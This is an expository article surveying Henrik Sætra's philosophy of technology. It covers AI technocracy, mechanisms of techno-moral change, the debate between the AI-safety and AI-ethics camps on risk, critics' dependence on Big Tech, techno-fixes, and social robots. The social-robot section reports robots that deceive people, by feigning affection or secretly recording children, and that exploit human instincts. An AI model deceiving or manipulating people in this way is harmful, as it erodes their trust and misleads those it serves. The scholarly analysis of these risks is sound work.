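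But some of his replies from 2020 do not fit his current views. He had already considered the argument that people learn by taking part, and he thought projects like WeBuildAI could answer it. If such systems offered both participation and efficiency, he saw little reason to accept worse policies. In 2025 he no longer thinks that entering preferences into a system is enough, because people have to meet and understand those who disagree with them. The technocracy also relied on people choosing a society's goals while AI chose the policies. He now thinks people discover their goals partly by arguing over policies. If so, a technocracy would remove much of what they need to set its direction.

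Sætra seems to have changed his mind gradually. By February 2021 he had written that there were "few reasons to believe" an AI technocracy would revitalise democracy in practice, or that it would avoid serious harms. He still presented his defence of the idea in Berlin in June 2022, according to a seminar notice from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2022). The same year he gave a talk called "Political cybernetics and the enduring value of human chaos", which the University of Oslo lists among his works.

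In his 2024 essay, Sætra gave AI a smaller role. He wrote that it should "facilitate deliberation, not replace it", but still hoped it could help identify the most effective climate policies. For example, a council could use AI to compare ten ways of cutting traffic emissions, then let residents debate which ones they would accept.

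## What has he written with Danaher, Coeckelbergh and others?

Sætra has written several papers with John Danaher, who works at the law school in Galway, Ireland. Sætra had earlier answered Danaher's objection about opaque AI in his 2020 article on technocracy. Their broadest joint paper is about how technology changes people's morals.

### How technology changes morality

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), Danaher and Sætra list six ways technology can affect morality, sorted into three domains. They focus on what people believe to be right or valuable and how people act on those beliefs, and take no position on whether moral truth itself ever changes. They accept that ideology, culture and material limits also shape morality.

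| Domain | What technology does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional: how people make moral choices | Changes the options | Ventilators keep a body alive after the brain has died, so doctors can preserve its organs |
| Decisional | Changes the costs of choosing | Contraception lowers the risk of unwanted pregnancy |
| Relational: how people relate to others | Enables new relationships | People befriend distant strangers, and perhaps robots |
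| Relational | Changes burdens and expectations | Email and phones lead employers to expect quick replies |
| Relational | Changes the balance of power | Car buyers compare prices online before they deal with a seller |
| Perceptual: how people see a situation | Supplies new information, mental models and metaphors | Ultrasound shows parents a foetus as a separate being |

Contraception is one of their fullest examples. Sex outside marriage used to carry a high risk of pregnancy, which was one reason for the taboo against it. Cheap and effective contraception cut that risk from upwards of 85% a year to less than 5%, according to figures they cite, and in many places the taboo gave way to acceptance. Drawing on the economist Marina Adshade, they add that some of the people who followed the new norm used no contraception, or used it and it failed, so more children were born to unmarried parents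 and the stigma of having children outside marriage weakened too.

The taxonomy identifies a route by which contraception could have changed attitudes, but it doesn't measure how much of the change came that way. Danaher and Sætra mention legal abortion but set it aside, and religion and women's employment were also changing. The six mechanisms also overlap. The two authors say that new burdens in a relationship are a special case of new options and costs, and that no option or cost affects people's morals until they notice it, so perception plays a part in all six. This overlap would matter a lot to someone trying to measure separate causes, but less to an engineer who wants a checklist of moral effects to consider, which is one of the uses Danaher and Sætra intend.

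The perceptual domain includes "robotomorphy", an idea from Sætra's earlier work. He fears that living and working with robots could lead people to see one another as machines, much as scientists who use rats as models of people may start to think of people as rat-like. People might then treat any departure from machine-like rationality as a fault to remove, and accept the kind of algorithmic nudging he had criticised in his work on liberty.

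In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) offer a "friendly amendment" to the taxonomy, which they think leaves out the role of moral concepts. The ventilator, for example, kept patients' hearts beating after their brains had irreversibly stopped working. Whether doctors could switch off the machine or take organs depended on how people classified these patients. After a Harvard Medical School committee reported on the question in 1968, the concept of "brain death" became more widely accepted and helped to justify both practices.

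Hopster and colleagues propose two stages, in which technology first changes people's choices, relationships or perceptions, and concepts then turn those changes into rights and duties. They do not want to add concepts as a seventh mechanism, because concepts are involved in all three domains. Familiar concepts can also hold change back. For instance, if people go on believing that only humans can have moral rights, intelligent robots won't get any.

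How much this corrects the original depends on how strong the claim is. The weakest version is that concepts often shape moral change. A stronger one is that they always do, because a change isn't moral until it affects how people apply words like "duty". The strongest is that the concepts themselves have to change. Hopster and colleagues find the second version plausible but do not fully defend any of them. The ventilator example supports them well, since permission to take organs depended on the patient counting as dead. (Danaher and Sætra had mentioned the new definition of death, but as a result of the change and not as part of how it happened.) Emails are a harder case, because people can blame a colleague for replying slowly without any new concept.

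Danaher and Sætra do not appear to have published a reply. They invited others to refine the taxonomy, and the amendment leaves their six mechanisms in place, so they have little reason to object to it.

### Short-term and long-term AI risks

Sætra's most direct contribution to the debate on AI safety is another 2023 paper with Danaher. In March that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development. The Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

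Many AI ethics researchers objected. Ryan Calo argued that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, degrading information and using up natural resources. Mark Riedl pointed out that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson suspected an attempt to interfere with the European Union's upcoming AI Act.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and Danaher describe two camps. The "AI safety" camp works on artificial general intelligence, extinction and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and is mostly willing to treat risk as quantifiable. The "AI ethics" camp works on harms such as bias and discrimination, and more often sees arguments about risk as arguments about power. Sætra and Danaher consider the split arbitrary and unnecessary, partly because the two sides may be discussing different aspects of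 risk without realising it.

They propose borrowing from corporate risk management, where executives routinely deal with very different dangers at once. A risk matrix places each danger by likelihood and impact. In their illustration, runaway AI that causes human extinction is unlikely but would have a very high impact. Bias and discrimination are extremely likely but have a lower potential impact. The environmental effects of data centres are also highly likely, with a medium or low impact compared with an industry like construction. They stress that a proper analysis could change any of these placements.

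The response should then be in proportion to the risk and fit with the responses to other risks. A chemicals company, for example, has to prevent spills this year while preparing for a future in which its whole business model may fail. It would be odd for its executives to argue about which of these was the real problem. Recognising a risk doesn't commit anyone to drastic action. An organisation can tolerate the risk, reduce it, transfer it (to an insurer, for instance) or stop the activity that causes it.

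This would help the debate because each side would have to state its objection in a form the other could answer. A critic of extinction warnings might say that regulators have limited attention and are giving too much of it to an unlikely event. Someone worried about extinction could then dispute the likelihood, or argue that regulators can deal with both.

Sætra and Danaher admit that this will not satisfy everyone. The linguist Emily Bender had written that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres had linked the ideas of those who warn of existential risk to eugenics. Critics with such views are unlikely to fill in a matrix with the other side. At best, the two sides might cooperate on a few measures they both want, such as audits of algorithms or bans on military uses of AI.

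Even people who are willing to take part would have trouble placing human extinction on the matrix. A matrix works well when likelihoods can be estimated from past events, but human extinction has no such record, and its likelihood is one of the main things the camps disagree about. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten would not accept "low" as a neutral starting point. Even a small probability of everyone dying could justify enormous spending, so agreeing on where to put the risk would not settle how much to do about it. The label "long-term" is also misleading for anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years.

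The paper's better argument may be Sætra and Danaher's example of a society that gradually loses control over its water and electricity because it relies on AI to run them. This danger belongs to neither camp. It is less remote than extinction but much larger than a single biased decision, and people from both camps have reason to work on it.

The paper did not end the dispute. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, that they take short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously, which is half of what Sætra and Danaher wanted. But the paper's subtitle rejects a focus on "AGI and Longtermist Abstractions", so the disagreement about framing remains. Sætra (2025) also described continuing public attacks between the ethics and safety groups in *To Post or Not to Post*, and repeated that people can work on more than one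 problem at once.

Sætra's published view is that extinction from AI is unlikely, but that the risk is real enough to deserve a proportionate response. The University of Oslo lists his 2024 appearance on NRK's *Debatten* under the title "Er kunstig intelligens slutten?" ("Is artificial intelligence the end?"), but does not record his answer. He also wrote about a more immediate danger that year, asking with Kristian Høegh Mysen in *Aftenposten* whether AI that kills could be a good thing.

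### Criticising Big Tech while depending on it

A researcher who finds that a social network harms its users has to decide whether to publicise the finding on that network. Sætra, Danaher and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, call this the AI ethicist's dilemma. Their 2023 paper *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* extends it to researchers who work for the companies. Their example is Gebru, who tried to change Google from the inside and was "seemingly forced out of her job" after co-writing an article on the dangers of large language models. She then founded an independent institute, but independence is hard to achieve because such institutes and universities often take money from the same companies.

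An ethicist inside a company can reach the people who make decisions, and one who uses the company's platforms can reach a large audience. But every post makes the network a little more attractive, and tolerating critics makes the company look open-minded. An ethicist who stays outside avoids helping the company but may reach nobody.

The three philosophers apply the main ethical theories. Someone concerned with virtue will worry about hypocrisy, which also makes a critic less persuasive. Someone who judges by consequences can justify using a platform to condemn it, but only if the good done outweighs the harm of supporting it. A follower of Kant has to ask what would happen if every critic made the same exception. The philosophers recommend combining the two strategies and putting serious effort into politics and regulation, because they think the problems come from the whole economic and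 legal system, not just a few companies.

The argument from consequences is weaker than it looks, because one academic's account adds almost nothing to a network with hundreds of millions of users but may greatly increase the number of people who hear the criticism. In *To Post or Not to Post*, Sætra responds with the philosopher Christopher Kutz's idea of complicity, which holds that people can share responsibility for a harm they produce together even if no individual made much difference.

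That article is about X, formerly Twitter. Sætra distinguishes between describing a technology's effects, judging them, and acting on that judgement. He calls the last of these "action AI ethics". He calls himself a hypocrite because he wrote about the dilemma but kept using X until mid-2024. His model for action is the Norwegian environmental philosopher Arne Næss, who held that people who accept the principles of deep ecology are obliged to help bring about the changes it requires.

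Sætra thinks ethicists have to recognise this obligation for themselves, and that no one can impose it on them. This respects people's disagreements, but it also lets a critic of X who wants to stay there decline the obligation. He notes that he has a secure job in a safe country, and suggests that established researchers lead controversial campaigns so that junior colleagues are less exposed to the risks.

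He also hopes that opposition to X could unite the ethics camp, which worries about hate speech and discrimination, with the safety camp, which worries about people who want to speed up AI development. That would put into practice the limited cooperation he and Danaher had discussed. However, one of his proposed principles equates any support for X with support for Donald Trump and the MAGA movement, so a conservative who feared runaway AI would be unlikely to accept it.

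### Climate policy, techno-fixes and Norway's AI billion

Coeckelbergh has also studied how societies can use AI against climate change without undermining democracy, in a project described on the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change* page. His paper with Sætra, *Climate change and the political pathways of AI* (2023), discusses the same tension as a dilemma between technocracy and democracy.

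Coeckelbergh and Sætra identify two political pathways for AI and examine the assumptions behind each, using the idea of "critical junctures". In political science, a critical juncture is a period when choices are unusually open and have effects that are hard to reverse. This points to a possible difficulty with Sætra's 2020 defence of technocracy, which relied on humans being able to take over if the AI system failed. If a country had spent decades building its institutions around the system, taking back control could be very difficult. They also ask what part human experts should play and which level of government should make these decisions.

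The same article raises the problem of techno-solutionism, a term Sætra later tried to redefine with Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology. In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems* (2024), they complain that critics use "techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism" loosely, and mostly as insults. They want definitions that both admirers and critics of technology could accept.

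They use "techno-fix" to mean a technological remedy for a social problem that works with little use of political power or economic incentives to change people's behaviour, and without any change in social norms. In one old example, passengers jumped onto open streetcars and sometimes fell off. Bans and fines did not work well, but closed streetcars removed the danger without anyone having to persuade the passengers. A less sensible proposal came from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who popularised the idea in the 1960s and suggested preventing riots by giving Black people air conditioners and free electricity.

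Techno-solutionism is more ambitious. Sætra and Selinger define it as confidence, driven by technology, that people can overcome social problems, usually in ways that significantly alter social norms. Examples include radical geoengineering and replacing political institutions with computer systems that manage the economy.

Sætra and Selinger disagree with the writer Evgeny Morozov, who popularized "solutionism" as a term of abuse. Morozov thinks solutionists misunderstand social problems, sometimes invent them, and sometimes disguise self-interest as altruism. Sætra and Selinger reply that people's motives are hard to know and that selfish people can still do good, so critics should have to show what is wrong with a particular proposal rather than just call it solutionist.

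This is fairer to people who propose new technology, and it separates an electric car from a government run by computers. But Morozov's word also meant treating political problems as technical ones, the mistake Sætra's 2023 book was about, and the new vocabulary has no word for that. The new boundary is also hard to apply, because Sætra and Selinger list electric vehicles as a techno-fix, yet Norway used large tax exemptions to get people to buy them, which is more than a minimal economic incentive.

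In September 2023 the Norwegian government promised at least a billion kroner for AI research over five years. Sætra responded that year in *Morgenbladet* with Selinger, Danaher, Coeckelbergh, Maja van der Velden and Harald Borgebund, a political philosopher at Østfold. The headline, "En KI-milliard for din tekno-optimisme" ("An AI billion for your techno-optimism"), suggests that they objected more to the hopes behind the funding than to AI research itself. Sætra and van der Velden also wrote "En minister for teknologioptimister" ("A minister for technology optimists") for *Klassekampen* that year.

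The writers had a stake in this, because research on AI's social effects competes for funding with research on building AI. They could still be right, since a government that funds only development will learn less about the harms. Both headlines use optimism as a criticism, which is close to the habit that Sætra and Selinger criticised a year later. But newspapers often write their own headlines, so this is only weak evidence of a change of mind.

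### Social robots, deception and trust

Most of Sætra's central claims about social robots come from articles he wrote alone. In *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* (2020), he argues that robots exploit instincts that evolved for dealing with other people. Humans are quick to look for minds, intentions and feelings, and they never had to evolve a way to tell people from machines. Even a robot vacuum cleaner can seem upset to its owner. PARO, a therapeutic robot seal, uses similar responses to engage elderly people with dementia.

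In the article, Sætra answers a question from the psychologist Yıldız about whether AI could become a partner to humans. He says it already has, in the sense that people treat robots as partners, whether or not the robots are capable of empathy or trust. Children normally learn what a tool is for from an adult, but a child may respond to a social robot directly. He worries about what happens to people when more and more of their relationships are with things that have no mind.

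"Parasitic" is a strong word for this, because parasites harm their hosts, and a robotic seal can use the same instincts to calm a frightened patient. Sætra accepts that people may welcome some of this exploitation, for example if it makes a robot a better teacher. But he also cites research that casts some doubt on how well that would work, in which children shared attention with a robot but did not learn from it as they did from a person.

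A robot that acts as if it cares about someone may deceive them even if nobody intended any harm. In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021), Sætra argues that such deception is best understood through its effects on the person deceived, and that its long-term consequences deserve more attention. Human cooperation relies on trust, and people who keep discovering that friendly signals mean nothing may become warier of them, even from other people. Sætra limits this prediction mainly to modern western societies, and testing it would take years of observation.

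Danaher approaches the subject differently in *Robot Betrayal*, which separates three kinds of deception. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, appear to have an inner state that it lacks, or hide a capacity that it has. A toy that seems fond of a child is an example of the second kind, and one that secretly records the child is an example of the third. On Sætra's approach, the affectionate toy could do more damage than the recording one if it changed what the child expects from friends.

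Sætra also wrote *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda, with Aroyo, de Bruyne and seven others, including Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a legal scholar at Leiden University. They point out that there is little research on what happens when people trust robots and autonomous systems too much. This concern seems to be the opposite of Sætra's fear that trust will decline, but too much trust could lead to that decline, since people who rely on a machine too heavily are more likely to feel let down by it.

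Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga also worked with Christine Dahl and Anders Nordahl-Hansen, an autism researcher at Østfold, on "Normativity assumptions in social robots for autistic children", which the University of Oslo lists as a 2022 contribution. Designers often build such robots to help children practise social skills like making eye contact or taking turns. The title presumably refers to the assumption that children should learn to behave as non-autistic people do. A robot that rewards eye contact might give a child a skill they want, or teach them to put up with discomfort so that other people feel at ease. Measuring whether the child makes more eye contact cannot show which has happened, so designers would also need to ask autistic people which skills are worth practising.
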